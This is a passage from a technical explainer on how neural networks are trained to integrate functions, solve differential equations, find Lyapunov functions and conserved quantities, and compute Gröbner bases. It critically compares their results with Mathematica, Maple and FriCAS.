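The second step works because c occurs only once in the tree, so the program can undo the operations around it one at a time, starting from the outermost. In the example, it undid a multiplication by x, a logarithm and a division by x. This can fail if c occurs twice. No formula in the usual functions solves y = c·log(x + c) for c, because isolating one c leaves the other on the opposite side of the equation.

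Lample and Charton treat all their functions as invertible, which is not strictly true of sine. The program solves y = sin(x + c) for c, which gives c = arcsin y − x, and then differentiates to get the equation y' = √(1 − y²). But the slope of sin(x + c) is cos(x + c), and the square root is never negative, so the recorded solution satisfies the equation only where cos(x + c) is not negative.

Since c is arbitrary, many formulas can describe the same family of solutions. The program uses a short one. For example, it replaces x + x·tan 3 + cx + 1 with cx + 1, because c + 1 + tan 3 is just as arbitrary as c.

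### Eliminating two constants

For second-order equations, the program repeats the procedure. It draws a function with two constants, c₁ and c₂, eliminates c₂, and then eliminates c₁ from the result. Take y = c₁eˣ + c₂e⁻ˣ:

- Solving for c₂ gives c₂ = y·eˣ − c₁e²ˣ.
- Differentiating gives 0 = eˣ·(y' + y) − 2c₁e²ˣ, which no longer contains c₂.
- Solving for c₁ gives c₁ = ½e⁻ˣ·(y' + y).
- Differentiating again gives 0 = ½e⁻ˣ·(y'' − y), because the two y' terms cancel.

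The equation is therefore y'' − y = 0. Differentiating c₁eˣ + c₂e⁻ˣ twice does return the same function.

The program ensures that it can solve for c₂ by giving it a single leaf, as before. It can't do the same for c₁, because it has to differentiate before solving for c₁, and differentiation copies parts of a formula. For example, each constant occurs once in y = sin(c₁x) + c₂, but eliminating c₂ gives y' = c₁·cos(c₁x), where c₁ occurs twice and can't be isolated using the usual functions. Lample and Charton skip such cases, which make up about half of the candidates. The candidates that remain are disproportionately families in which c₁ is easy to isolate, such as those where it only multiplies a term.

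The training set for each order has 40 million pairs. The equations are longer than their solutions by an even larger factor than in backward-generated integration problems. First-order equations average 124 tokens and their solutions 23, while second-order equations average 149 tokens and their solutions 24. The longest equation in each set has 508 tokens, so the 512-token limit probably removed many longer ones. The 2019 model did best on integrals, next best on first-order equations and worst on second-order equations.

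### Equations the method cannot produce

Every first-order equation from this method has the form ∂F/∂x + y'·∂F/∂y = 0, in which y' occurs only to the first power and never inside another function. The program can therefore never produce (y')² = 4y, although its solutions, (x + c)², are simple. Given y = (x + c)², it produces y' = 2√y instead. The family c·log(x + c) also satisfies a first-order equation,

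y = x·y'/(1 − y')·log(x/(1 − y'))

but y' occurs three times in it, once inside the logarithm. In second-order equations, y'' is under the same restriction, while y' is free. One of Lample and Charton's examples contains the terms 4x⁴yy'' and −8x⁴(y')².

The method also misses every equation without an elementary solution. One is y' = e^(x²), because e^(x²) has no elementary antiderivative. Davis points to equations whose solutions are special functions (non-elementary functions with standard names), such as Bessel's equation x²y'' + xy' + (x² − 16)y = 0. One could add Bessel functions to the generator, but Davis reckons that the number of possible solutions would then grow exponentially, because each Bessel function takes two inputs, an order and an argument. The test equations came from the same generator, so they had only elementary solutions, while Mathematica was also searching among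 the special functions.

Other equations have solutions that one can describe but not write as a formula for y. For example, the solutions of y'·(1 + 1/y) = 1 satisfy y + log y = x + c, which cannot be solved for y in elementary functions. The program starts from a formula for y, so it never generates such equations.

### When going backward is itself hard

The same reversal can make training data for any problem that a program can compute from its answer, but this is harder for some problems than for others. A Gröbner basis, for example, is a set of polynomials equivalent to a given set but easier to solve. Algorithms can find one, although their running time can grow doubly exponentially. To go backward, a program has to sample a Gröbner basis and turn it into a different but equivalent set. In *CALT*, Kera, Arakawa and Sato (2025) present this as a new problem for computer algebra. A method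 from 2024 does it for some systems with finitely many solutions, but Shafiq and colleagues find its data "quite biased" in the relative lengths of the two sets. They add that checking is also difficult, because a program can easily check that a set is a Gröbner basis but not that it is the basis of the original polynomials.

### Lyapunov functions

*Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) applied backward generation to a problem that mathematicians have had no general method for solving for 130 years. The problem concerns systems of equations such as x' = f(x, y) and y' = g(x, y), where x and y change over time and x' and y' are now their rates of change. Suppose both rates are 0 at the origin, so a system that starts there stays there. The origin is stable if solutions that start close enough to it stay close forever.

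Aleksandr Lyapunov proved in 1892 that the origin is stable if there is a function V(x, y) with these properties:

- V is 0 at the origin and positive everywhere else.
- V grows without limit far from the origin.
- V never increases along a solution, which means that ∂V/∂x·f + ∂V/∂y·g ≤ 0 everywhere.

V is like the height of a bowl. A solution can't climb the sides, so it can't get away from the bottom. For x' = −x and y' = −y, the function V = x² + y² works, since its rate of change is −2x² − 2y². Nobody knows a general method for finding V or for telling whether one exists. For small polynomial systems, programs such as SOSTOOLS can search for a V that is a sum of squares of polynomials. The search quickly requires too much computation as systems grow, and some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial V at all.

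Going backward, a program draws V first and then needs a system along which V never increases. The easiest choice is to move straight downhill, with x' = −∂V/∂x and y' = −∂V/∂y, but then finding V from the system only requires integration. Alfarano and colleagues therefore multiply each downhill rate by the square of a random function, which is never negative, and add random motion along the contour lines of V, which leaves its value unchanged.

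For V = x² + y², the downhill rates are −2x and −2y. Suppose the program multiplies the first by 1 and the second by x². The direction (2y, −2x) is sideways, and the program might multiply it by y. Adding the two parts gives

x' = −2x + 2y²
y' = −2x²y − 2xy

Along any solution, V changes at the rate 2x·x' + 2y·y' = −4x² − 4x²y², which is never positive. The sideways terms cancel in this sum, but their presence in the system makes V much harder to guess from the equations.

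The program must also avoid giving clues about V in the equations, so it leaves the sideways directions unscaled, then expands and simplifies the equations. Scaling the directions to length 1 would put the steepness of V in the denominators, where a network could learn to read it. The program also makes up to five systems from each V. A network trained on one system per V solved 58% of a test set from another generator, compared with 73% for up to five systems per V. With up to 100, the score fell to 68%, probably because the network then trained on too few different functions.

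The researchers generated a million polynomial systems this way and another million with functions such as cosines and exponentials. They also made 100,000 solved polynomial systems in the forward direction, using a sum-of-squares solver. This took about 220 times as much computing time per system as backward generation.

### How well the Lyapunov network did

The network trained on backward polynomial systems solved nearly all new systems from the same generator and 73% of the forward ones. Backward training transferred much less well for integrals, where the highest score on forward problems was 27.5%. Alfarano and colleagues conclude that the network is not just learning to undo the generator. But it scored only 35% on a second forward set, which asks for barrier functions, a weaker kind of V that may be 0 away from the origin. Adding just 300 solved barrier-function examples to the million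 backward ones raised that score to 89%, and the score on forward Lyapunov problems from 73% to 83%.

For a harder test, the researchers drew random systems without knowing whether these had a Lyapunov function, and discarded only those that a simple test showed to be unstable. Each network proposed 50 candidate functions per system, and a verifier checked them. The researchers compared the networks with findlyap, their own Python counterpart to the sum-of-squares search in SOSTOOLS, and with earlier neural tools. The best of these earlier tools was LyzNet, which trains a new network for every system.

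| Random systems | Number | findlyap | LyzNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, 2–3 equations | 65,215 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Polynomial, 2–5 equations | 60,412 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Non-polynomial, 2–3 equations | 19,746 | – | 3.5% | 12.7% |

Nobody knows how many of these systems are stable, so the highest possible score is unknown. LyzNet and similar tools are also designed to find functions that work in a limited region, which is easier than finding the global functions sought here.

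A candidate is harder to check than an integral, because the verifier must prove that an inequality holds at every point. For polynomials, it can do this exactly by writing the expressions as sums of squares. The 12.7% for non-polynomial systems comes from a numerical search for violations, which can miss some. The figure falls to 8.3% with a stricter method that gives guarantees within a ball around the origin. Alfarano and colleagues attribute such gaps to timeouts, which count as failures.

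One of the network's answers concerns the system x' = −x + xy, y' = −y, which is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function. Given 100 candidates, a network trained on non-polynomial systems proposed V = log(1 + 5x²) + y². Its rate of change is

(10x²·(y − 1 − y²) − 2y²)/(1 + 5x²)

The inner bracket, y − 1 − y², is at most −3/4, so V never increases. Mathematicians had published a similar function for this system in 2011, so the network's result was already known.

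Alfarano and colleagues also gave 75 systems to 25 master's students who were taking a course on the subject. Each student had 30 minutes for three systems. The students solved 7 of the 75, or 9.3%, while the best network solved 84% of the set from which the problems came. SOSTOOLS can solve every problem in that set, so the gap reflects the students' time limit more than the network's ability to do research mathematics.

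The transformer ranks lower in a newer test. In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) tried it on 600 systems from the same three families, allowing every method 300 seconds per system. The transformer solved 141. SOSTOOLS solved 174, although it could attempt only the 400 polynomial systems, of which the transformer solved 81. The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, because V had to work only in a bounded region in this test, while the transformer had trained on global functions. Still, SOSTOOLS solved nearly twice as many systems as findlyap, which solved 92. This suggests that the 2024 study compared its network with a fairly weak version of the sum-of-squares method.

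Fu and colleagues also found that many of the transformer's answers failed because they had suitable terms but the wrong coefficients. When they kept the terms and recalculated the coefficients by numerical optimization, the transformer's score rose from 141 to 263. Their own system uses a small language model to choose only the terms and an optimizer to find the coefficients. It solved 326 of the 600 systems, along with 92 of 109 from the control literature. Of those 109, SOSTOOLS solved 68 and the original transformer solved 41.

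### Conserved quantities

The formula F(x, y) from the first-order method equals the constant c along any solution, so F is a conserved quantity, like energy in a system without friction. Mathematicians call such a quantity a first integral, although it is not an antiderivative. In *FISolver*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find conserved quantities for systems of two equations. This approach also covers cases that Lample and Charton's method misses, because it doesn't require solving for y. For the equation y'·(1 + 1/y) = 1, the quantity y + log y − x is conserved even though y has no elementary formula.

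A quantity V(t, x, y) is conserved if its total rate of change is zero:

∂V/∂t + ∂V/∂x·x' + ∂V/∂y·y' = 0

Once a program has drawn V and an equation for x', the condition that V stays constant gives a linear equation for y'. If V = x² + y² and x' = y, then 2x·y + 2y·y' = 0, so y' = −x. This is the harmonic oscillator, which describes a weight on a spring with position x and velocity y. V is its energy, up to a constant factor. In larger systems, a program can draw several conserved quantities and solve one linear equation for each missing rate. Zhong and colleagues solve these equations with SymPy and reject any system in which a variable's rate depends only on that variable and time.

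They generated 400,000 training pairs, in which V has at most six operators. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model already trained on mathematical text, instead of starting with a random network. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, here by adjusting a small set of added weights.

The fine-tuned model then went through reinforcement learning, in which it proposes answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. A conserved quantity scores 100, even if it differs from the recorded one. A wrong but well-formed answer scores 50·e^(−L/10), where L is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to get the recorded answer. An answer with one wrong token therefore still scores about 45, and one with twenty scores about 7. In one example, the fine-tuned model had found the component log(x − y) but combined it wrongly with time. After reinforcement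 learning, it gave the correct log(x − y)/t.

Zhong and colleagues tested the model on two sets from their generator. The "normal" set resembles the training data, and the "hard" set contains nonlinear systems that depend on time. The reinforcement learning shown here used 1,000 hard examples.

| | Candidates | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 5 | 12.9% | 2.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 5 | 43.2% | 26.1% |
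| After reinforcement learning | 5 | 41.8% | 33.5% |
| After fine-tuning | 70 | 72.7% | 62.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 70 | 74.7% | 63.7% |
| Mathematica | – | 74.0% | 23.3% |

Most of the final score comes from fine-tuning and the large number of candidates. With 70 candidates, reinforcement learning adds only 1.5 points on the hard set. Partial credit still mattered. When only correct answers earned points, reinforcement learning on 5,000 ordinary examples cut the normal score with 70 candidates from 72.7% to 49.5%. Zhong and colleagues think the model had begun to produce near-copies of the same answer, which wastes the extra candidates.

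FISolver's 63.7% and Mathematica's 23.3% are scores on different tasks. Mathematica has no command for finding conserved quantities, so the researchers used its general solver for differential equations. Finding a general solution of a two-equation system amounts to finding two independent conserved quantities, while FISolver has to find only one. A system built around one simple conserved quantity may have no second one that anyone can write down.

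The comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a general language model from 2025, is also uneven. DeepSeek solved 42.8% of the hard set with one attempt per problem, while FISolver solved 63.7% with 70 attempts and 33.5% with five. FISolver is more efficient, since 70 of its short answers use fewer tokens than one DeepSeek response.

Zhong and colleagues then tried equations of the form x'' = (Ax + Bt + C)/(Dx + Et + F), whose conserved quantities can have dozens of operators. The model trained on short formulas did poorly on these. InSyDE, a specialized program, can solve many of them with its slowest search strategy. The researchers trained a second language model on about 2,000 of InSyDE's answers to write similar formulas, and generated a system from each formula it wrote. A model trained on this data solved 28.4% of a test set that InSyDE's slow strategy had solved completely. Adding 7,000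 examples solved by InSyDE raised this to 35.4%. InSyDE's two faster strategies solved 9.8% and 22.6% of the same set.

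## Training the model and checking its answers

Lample and Charton trained an ordinary transformer on these pairs. It had six layers, each with eight attention heads, which are attention operations that run in parallel with their own weights. It represented each token by a list of 512 numbers. The basic translation model in the 2017 paper that introduced transformers had the same settings. Lample and Charton found that larger networks did no better.

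They trained the model with Adam, a standard method that adjusts each number in the model by an amount based on that number's recent history. The learning rate, which scales all the adjustments, was 10⁻⁴. Each step averaged over 256 problems, so one pass through 40 million pairs took about 156,000 steps.

### What training rewards

At each position in a recorded answer, the training penalty, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct next token. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p falls.

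Suppose the problem is to integrate 1/x and the recorded answer is log x. The answer log(2x) is also correct, because it differs from log x only by the constant log 2. In prefix notation, both answers begin with the token log, but the next token is x for log x and × for log(2x). If the network gives x a probability of 0.6, the loss at this position is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. The loss is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to ×, which can lead to log(2x), or to +, which can lead to the wrong answer log(x + 1).

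Training therefore rewards the model for matching the recorded sequence, not for being mathematically correct. A later open-source package for training transformers on mathematical problems also computes the loss in one component and checks for alternative correct answers in another, as described in its manual, *Int2Int* (Charton, 2025).

### A small beam search

Consider the integrand cos x/(1 + sin²x), whose antiderivative is arctan(sin x). Suppose a network assigns these invented probabilities:

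- For the first token, log has 0.55 and arctan has 0.40.
- After log, sin has 0.50 and cos has 0.30.
- After arctan, sin has 0.95.
- After any of these pairs, x has 1.

Taking the most probable token each time gives log(sin x), which is wrong. A beam search of width 2 keeps both log and arctan after the first step. It then scores each continuation by multiplying its token probabilities: 0.38 for arctan sin, 0.275 for log sin and 0.165 for log cos. It keeps the best two and adds x to each, returning arctan(sin x) and log(sin x). The candidates now include the correct answer, arctan(sin x), which ranks first in this example.

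Ranking answers by the product of their token probabilities would favour short ones, because every extra token lowers the product. Lample and Charton therefore ranked complete answers by the average log-probability per token. The network can write a sequence that is not a formula, such as + 2 × 3, in which × lacks an operand. This happened so rarely that they simply counted such sequences as wrong.

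Beam search with a width of 50 extends 50 partial answers at every step, so it takes roughly 50 times as much computation as a search with a width of 1.

### Checking the candidates

For an integral, SymPy differentiates each candidate, which removes any added constant, and compares the result with the integrand. For a differential equation, it substitutes the candidate for y and checks whether the equation holds.

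Substituting the network's answer into the equation matters because a correct solution can differ from the recorded one in more than form. The equation xy' − y + x = 0 from the previous section has the recorded solution x·log(c/x). The network might write cx − x·log x instead. Its derivative is c − log x − 1, so xy' equals cx − x·log x − x, which is y − x, and the equation holds. But subtracting one solution from the other does not give 0, because c in the network's solution corresponds to log c in the recorded one.

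Substituting a formula into a differential equation can show that it is a solution, but not that it is the general solution. For example, eˣ satisfies y'' − y = 0, but the general solution, c₁eˣ + c₂e⁻ˣ, has two arbitrary constants. The test that Lample and Charton describe does not count constants, so it can accept an incomplete answer. Such answers were probably rare, since the solutions in the training data included these constants.

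"Accuracy at beam 50" means that at least one of 50 candidates passed this check. The other 49 may all be wrong, and the correct one may rank last. The score therefore measures the network and SymPy together, and anyone who wants the same accuracy in practice has to run the check.

### Accuracy on held-out problems

Lample and Charton tested the model on 5,000 new problems of each kind, drawn from the same generators as the training data. The table gives the percentage solved.

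| Beam width | Forward integrals | Backward integrals | Integrals by parts | First-order equations | Second-order equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.6 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 77.6 | 43.0 |
| 10 | 95.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 90.5 | 73.0 |
| 50 | 96.2 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 94.0 | 81.2 |

The integral columns report scores from different networks. The forward score comes from a network trained only on forward pairs, and the backward score from one trained only on backward pairs. The scores for integration by parts match those of a network trained on backward and by-parts pairs. A network trained on all three kinds did about as well on backward and by-parts problems, but solved only 89.1% of forward problems at beam 1 and 94.3% at beam 50.

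For integrals, the model's first answer is usually right, and a wide beam removes most of the remaining errors. On backward problems, it cuts failures from about 80 in 5,000 to 15. For second-order equations, the first answer is wrong more often than right, and almost half of the final score comes from checking other candidates.

Lample and Charton explain the large gain by the number of equivalent solutions, which is greater when there are two constants. For example, c₁eˣ + c₂e⁻ˣ describes the same family as c₁·cosh x + c₂·sinh x. Their explanation leaves out a step, because every equivalent form passes the check, so having many of them doesn't in itself make the first answer wrong. It can still lower the rank of each correct answer, because the equivalent forms share the probability. Suppose the network assigns correct answers a total probability of 60%, spread evenly over ten forms, and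 assigns one wrong formula 10%. Each correct form then has only 6% and ranks below the wrong formula, so a wider beam is needed to reach one.

Equivalent forms probably don't fully explain the gain. Second-order equations are also the longest problems, and a low initial score leaves more room for improvement. Widening the beam from 10 to 50 still added 8.2 points, so an even wider beam might have solved more. These scores alone don't show whether the remaining failures come from the search or from the network's probabilities.

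### Ten ways to write one solution

Lample and Charton print the ten best candidates for this first-order equation:

162x·log x·y' + 2y³·log²x − 81y·log x + 81y = 0

| Candidate for y | Score |
|---|---|
| 9·√x·√(1/log x)/√(c + 2x) | −0.047 |
| 9·√x/(√(c + 2x)·√(log x)) | −0.056 |
| 9·√2·√x·√(1/log x)/(2·√(c + x)) | −0.115 |
| 9·√x·√(1/(c·log x + 2x·log x)) | −0.117 |
| 9·√2·√x/(2·√(c + x)·√(log x)) | −0.124 |
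| 9/√(c·log x/x + 2·log x) | −0.124 |
| 9·√x/√(c·log x + 2x·log x) | −0.139 |
| 9/(√(c/x + 2)·√(log x)) | −0.144 |
| 9·√(1/(c·log x/x + 2·log x)) | −0.205 |
| 9·√x·√(1/(c·log x + 2x·log x + log x)) | −0.232 |

All ten answers are correct. For x > 1, seven are the same function when c is the same. The two with √2 match the others if c is doubled, and the last matches if c is increased by 1. The scores are average log-probabilities per token, so −0.047 corresponds to a typical probability of about 95% per token and −0.232 to about 79%.

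Lample and Charton find this "very intriguing", because they never trained the network to recognize equivalent formulas. The training data may partly explain it. The recorded answers come from randomly drawn trees, so some probably contain separate square roots where others combine them into one. A network trained on both styles would spread its probability over both. To do this, it must handle roots and constants consistently, but the table doesn't show whether it has any general notion of equality.

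The example also shows that 50 candidates amount to fewer than 50 independent attempts. If the network had produced the wrong function here, ten of the candidates could have been versions of the same wrong answer.

### Starting from a translation model

Training on tens of millions of pairs takes a lot of computation, and a network that has already learned to translate languages might need fewer. Noorbakhsh, Sulaiman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Pretrained Language Models are Symbolic Mathematics Solvers too!* with mBART, a transformer with about 610 million parameters. They took a version trained to translate English into Romanian and fine-tuned it on one million pairs for each task. For comparison, they used the same pairs to train a network from scratch with the same width and the same number of layers and heads. The table shows the percentage solved at beam 1, with Lample and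 Charton's original scores in the last row.

| Network | Training pairs | Forward | Backward | By parts | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned mBART | 1 million | 87.4 | 92.2 | 86.2 | 62.2 | 17.9 |
| From scratch | 1 million | 79.4 | 83.4 | 87.4 | 71.8 | 39.9 |
| 2019 model | 20–60 million | 93.6 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 77.6 | 43.0 |

Pretraining raised accuracy on forward and backward integrals by eight or nine points. Noorbakhsh and colleagues describe the result as comparable accuracy with about 30 times less data. That description is generous, since the fine-tuned network made about five times as many errors on backward integrals as the 2019 model. It did slightly worse on integration by parts than the network trained from scratch, and much worse on differential equations.

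They suggest that equations need a kind of recursion that translation does not teach. A simpler explanation may be that the fine-tuned network went through its data only 15 times, while the other trained until it stopped improving, which took about 100 passes. With 10,000 or 100,000 pairs, the fine-tuned network was ahead on equations too, but it lost that advantage as the data grew.

The scoring may also have lowered the scores on differential equations. Noorbakhsh and colleagues subtract each answer from the recorded one and check whether the difference simplifies to 0. Taken literally, this test would reject cx − x·log x in the earlier example. They used the same test for both of their networks, so it affects the comparison between them less than the comparison with the 2019 model.

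The choice of language made little difference. Nine smaller translation models, covering English paired with Romanian, Greek, Arabic, French and Spanish, scored between 67.8% and 71.4% on backward integrals after fine-tuning on 100,000 examples per task. No language pair was best on every task. But the models often solved different problems, and at least one of the nine was right on 83.5% of backward integrals. A checker could therefore raise the score by picking out the correct answers, as it can with a wide beam.

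### What a check costs

Checking a beam of 50 candidates can take 50 differentiations and 50 attempts at simplification. Differentiation is quick, but SymPy's simplification can fail to confirm a correct candidate. That candidate then counts as wrong, so the reported accuracies may be slightly too low.

Testing the candidates at a few points first leaves fewer candidates to simplify. But if all 50 fail, the user learns nothing about whether an elementary answer exists.

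### Gröbner bases, where the check is harder

A set of polynomials generates all the polynomials that can be made by multiplying its members by any polynomials and adding the results. A Gröbner basis for that set, as discussed in the previous section, generates the same collection, and the leading term of every nonzero polynomial in the collection is divisible by the leading term of some member of the basis.

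For example, take the system x + 2y − 1 = 0 and x² − x + 2y² = 0. If terms with x come before terms without it, the simplest Gröbner basis is x + 2y − 1 and y² − y/3. The second polynomial contains only y, so y is 0 or 1/3. The first then gives x = 1 when y = 0 and x = 1/3 when y = 1/3.

Kera, Ishihara and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases*, trained transformers to write such bases. They drew random bases in which one polynomial contains only the last variable and each of the others expresses one variable in terms of it. They then disguised each basis by adding polynomial multiples of its members to one another, which is reversible and so leaves the collection unchanged. After training on a million pairs, the networks solved these percentages of 1,000 test systems:

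| Coefficients | 2 variables | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational numbers | 93.7 | 88.7 | 90.8 | 86.5 |
| Remainders modulo 7 | 72.3 | 78.1 | 71.3 | 84.3 |
| Remainders modulo 31 | 46.8 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 28.6 |

The scores don't fall steadily as the number of variables grows, partly because the researchers used sparser disguises for larger systems to limit their length. Many errors were only in the coefficients. For two variables modulo 31, the network chose the right terms 77.3% of the time. Modular arithmetic also lowers accuracy on simpler tasks. In experiments for the CALT library, Kera and colleagues found that a transformer multiplied polynomials correctly 81.2% of the time with integer coefficients but only 31.7% modulo 7. Having it write out the intermediate products raised its accuracy modulo 7 to 74.2%.

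Kambe, Maeda and Vaccon (2025), in *Geometric Generality of Transformer-Based Gröbner Basis Computation*, offer a possible reason for the gap. Under an unproved assumption, they show that a generalized version of the generator can produce systems so varied that no extra polynomial condition on the coefficients holds for all of them. The proof covers rational numbers but not remainders, and it does not address how often the possible systems occur.

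The two-variable system above is the smallest of the Katsura systems, a standard benchmark. When Kera and colleagues gave their networks Katsura systems with two to four variables, the outputs were not valid formulas. The networks answered some generated problems in under half a second when one or two conventional algorithms had failed to finish in 100 seconds. But in every such case Kera and colleagues list, another conventional algorithm finished in under 0.2 seconds, faster than the network.

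*HATSolver* (Malhou, Perret and Lauter, 2025) reduced the computation that attention requires by applying it first within each term and then between terms and polynomials. This change, together with training on gradually harder problems, made it possible to handle larger systems, with up to 13 variables, in arithmetic modulo 7.

All these tests could compare the network's answer directly with the recorded one, because a system has only one fully simplified Gröbner basis for a given ordering of terms. A user with a new system has no recorded answer. Confirming a proposed basis then takes three checks:

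1. The proposed set is a Gröbner basis. For each pair of members, a program cancels their leading terms against each other and divides what is left by the set. Every remainder must be 0.
2. Each original polynomial belongs to the collection that the proposed set generates. Dividing it by the set must leave 0.
3. Each proposed polynomial belongs to the collection that the original system generates.

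The first two checks are routine but not enough. In the example, the set x − 1 and y passes both but omits the solution x = y = 1/3. The single polynomial 1 also passes both for any system, although it would mean that the system has no solutions.

The third check rules out such answers, but division by the original polynomials is a reliable test only if they already form a Gröbner basis. If they don't, checking the answer usually means computing the basis conventionally, which is the work the network was meant to save. The conventional algorithm in *A probabilistic and deterministic modular algorithm for computing Groebner basis over Q* (2013) needs only the first two checks because, unlike a network, it reconstructs its candidate from bases computed for the same system modulo several primes.

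Another solution is to supply a certificate that lists, for each proposed polynomial, the multipliers that produce it from the original ones. A program can then verify the third condition by multiplying and adding. *f4ncgb* (2025), a program for polynomials whose variables do not commute, can output such certificates. Kera and colleagues' generator could in principle supply them for training too, because it turns each basis into a problem by reversible steps, but the network would have to output much longer answers.

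## Judging the comparison with Mathematica, Maple and Matlab

Lample and Charton also tested three commercial programs, Mathematica 12.0, Maple 2019 and Matlab R2019a, on their test problems. They ran all three on 500 integrals from the backward test set, and also ran Mathematica on 500 differential equations of each order. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Solver | Integrals | First-order equations | Second-order equations |
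|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica, 30 seconds | 84.0 | 77.2 | 61.6 |
| Maple | 67.4 | – | – |
| Matlab | 65.2 | – | – |
| 2019 model, 1 candidate | 98.4 | 81.2 | 40.8 |
| 2019 model, 10 candidates | 99.6 | 94.0 | 73.2 |
| 2019 model, 50 candidates | 99.6 | 97.0 | 81.0 |

An answer from a commercial program counted as a failure if it contained special functions or an unevaluated integral.

On integrals, the model's first answer was right for 492 of the 500 problems and Mathematica solved 420, a gap far too large to be luck. On first-order equations, the model's first answers were ahead by only 20 problems, and its score on the full set of 5,000 was 77.6%, almost the same as Mathematica's. On second-order equations, its first answers were behind by 104 problems, and it overtook Mathematica only with ten candidates and a verifier to pick out a correct one. Facebook AI announced in *Using neural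 networks to solve advanced mathematics equations* (2020) that its system outperforms traditional ones on integrals and on both orders of equation. For second-order equations, this is true only if the model is allowed several candidates.

The time limit made little difference. Mathematica solved 77.8% of the integrals within 5 seconds, 84.0% within 30 seconds and 84.6% within three minutes. At that point it was still working on 1.6% of them, so unlimited time could have raised its score to 86.2% at most.

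Other settings might have helped Mathematica more. In Quanta Magazine's *Symbolic Mathematics Finally Yields to Neural Networks*, Roger Germundsson, head of research and development at Wolfram, objected that the test used only Integrate and DSolve, of Mathematica's hundreds of solving tools. Desmond's later experiments suggest that settings matter. On 13,993 integrands built from arithmetic and powers, Mathematica failed 2,478 times in a first pass with a three-minute limit. After longer runs with other settings, such as different assumptions about the variable, 411 failures remained.

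### Long problems with short answers

Davis found the result impressive but called the claim to outperform Mathematica "very much overstated". He would limit it to enormously complex functions of x that contain no constants other than the integers from −5 to 5 and have a much smaller elementary antiderivative. He is right about the difference in length, but his restriction on constants is too tight, because simplification combines the small integers that the generator draws into larger ones. For example, the model solved an integral whose answer, arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²), has a coefficient of −14.

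His example is sin(sin(sin(sin x))), which takes five tokens in prefix notation. Its derivative is

cos x·cos(sin x)·cos(sin(sin x))·cos(sin(sin(sin x)))

which takes 17. With eight nested sines, the answer takes 9 tokens and the problem 51. Davis estimates that a derivative's length usually grows at least as the square of the original length. That fits deeply nested functions like this one, but the typical test problem was less extreme. Backward problems averaged only about three times the length of their answers.

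Length alone doesn't explain why symbolic programs had trouble. Richard Fateman, a computer algebra researcher, suggested a reason in the online discussion *Machine Learning people apparently built a symbolic integrator*, which Pasechnik started in 2019. Derivatives of random functions are usually sums, and many programs integrate a sum term by term. Fateman's example is e^(−x³)/x⁴, whose derivative is

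−3e^(−x³)/x² − 4e^(−x³)/x⁵

Neither term has an elementary antiderivative, although the sum does. Maxima, an open-source system, returned an answer in terms of incomplete gamma functions, which are special functions. Fateman checked numerically that this answer equals e^(−x³)/x⁴, but it would count as a failure under Lample and Charton's rule. They don't report how many of Mathematica's failures were correct answers of this kind.

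Risch's algorithm avoids the trap by treating the sum as a whole. Here it has to solve f = h' + g'·h with g = −x³ and f = −3/x² − 4/x⁵, and h = 1/x⁴ is a solution. FriCAS, with its more complete Risch implementation, is therefore a tougher opponent than the three commercial programs. Qian Yun ran it on Lample and Charton's published test sets, as Yun (2020) describes in *the "deep learning" "neural network" symbolic integrator*:

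- On the forward set, FriCAS solved 9,980 of 9,986 problems in 71 seconds, or 99.9%. The best network solved 95.6% of forward problems with ten candidates.
- On the backward set, FriCAS solved about 89.8% of 7,707 problems, with a limit of 10 seconds each. The networks trained on backward data solved over 99% with ten candidates. Yun didn't differentiate the answers to check them, so the FriCAS figure is approximate.

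The network therefore still beats a strong Risch implementation on backward problems, but by about 10 points instead of about 15, and it loses on forward problems. Neither set of problems is neutral. Lample and Charton left forward problems out of their comparison because a computer algebra system had already solved every one of them. By the same reasoning, backward problems favour the network, because it trained on millions of others from the same generator.

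The backward problems may also contain clues to their answers. Waldek Hebisch, a FriCAS developer, replied to Yun that unsimplified derivatives tend to show traces of the original function. For example, SymPy writes the derivative of tan x as tan²x + 1, and this expression appears in some of the test problems. Hebisch built his own generator from the published description, and FriCAS solved only 78% of the problems it generated. He had to guess some of the details, and the run exposed bugs that he later fixed, so this is only weak evidence that the original set was easier. Davis raised a similar concern about the order in which a program writes the factors of a derivative. Settling this requires tests on problems rewritten in equivalent forms.

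### Special functions and symbolic constants

Mathematica can integrate log(1 − x)/x, whose antiderivative is a special function called a polylogarithm. The 2019 model could not write this answer, and the test set contained no such problems. Germundsson called the functions in the data "a thin slice of possible expressions". As a rough indication of how thin, *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* reports that the integrand and antiderivative are both elementary in only 8,174 of the 47,745 examples in Maple's internal test suite.

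The Facebook group told Quanta Magazine that very simple modifications would extend the network to special functions. Davis largely agrees for integrals, because most of the special functions that arise take only one input and adding them would not enlarge the set of possible answers much. His worry about Bessel functions applies to differential equations. His objection limits what the 2019 comparison established, but it doesn't show that the method can't be extended.

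Davis was also "essentially certain" that the model could not integrate 1/(x² + a²), because its training integrals had no symbol for an unspecified constant such as a. The network could presumably learn to produce the answer, arctan(x/a)/a, from suitable examples. The network for differential equations already wrote answers containing an unspecified constant, c.

Still, unspecified constants make integration harder. The antiderivative of 1/(x² + b) involves an inverse tangent if b is positive and logarithms if b is negative, and it is −1/x if b is 0. A solver has to distinguish these cases or choose a form that covers several of them. In the newsgroup discussion *Using neural networks to solve advanced mathematics equations*, which Luschny started in 2020, Fateman argued that leaving out such constants simplifies the problem enormously. Another participant noted that Maple's Risch integrator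 for expressions with roots also seems to reject unspecified constants. Handling these constants is a gap in the network's abilities, but symbolic programs have gaps here too.

### Integrands that need rewriting first

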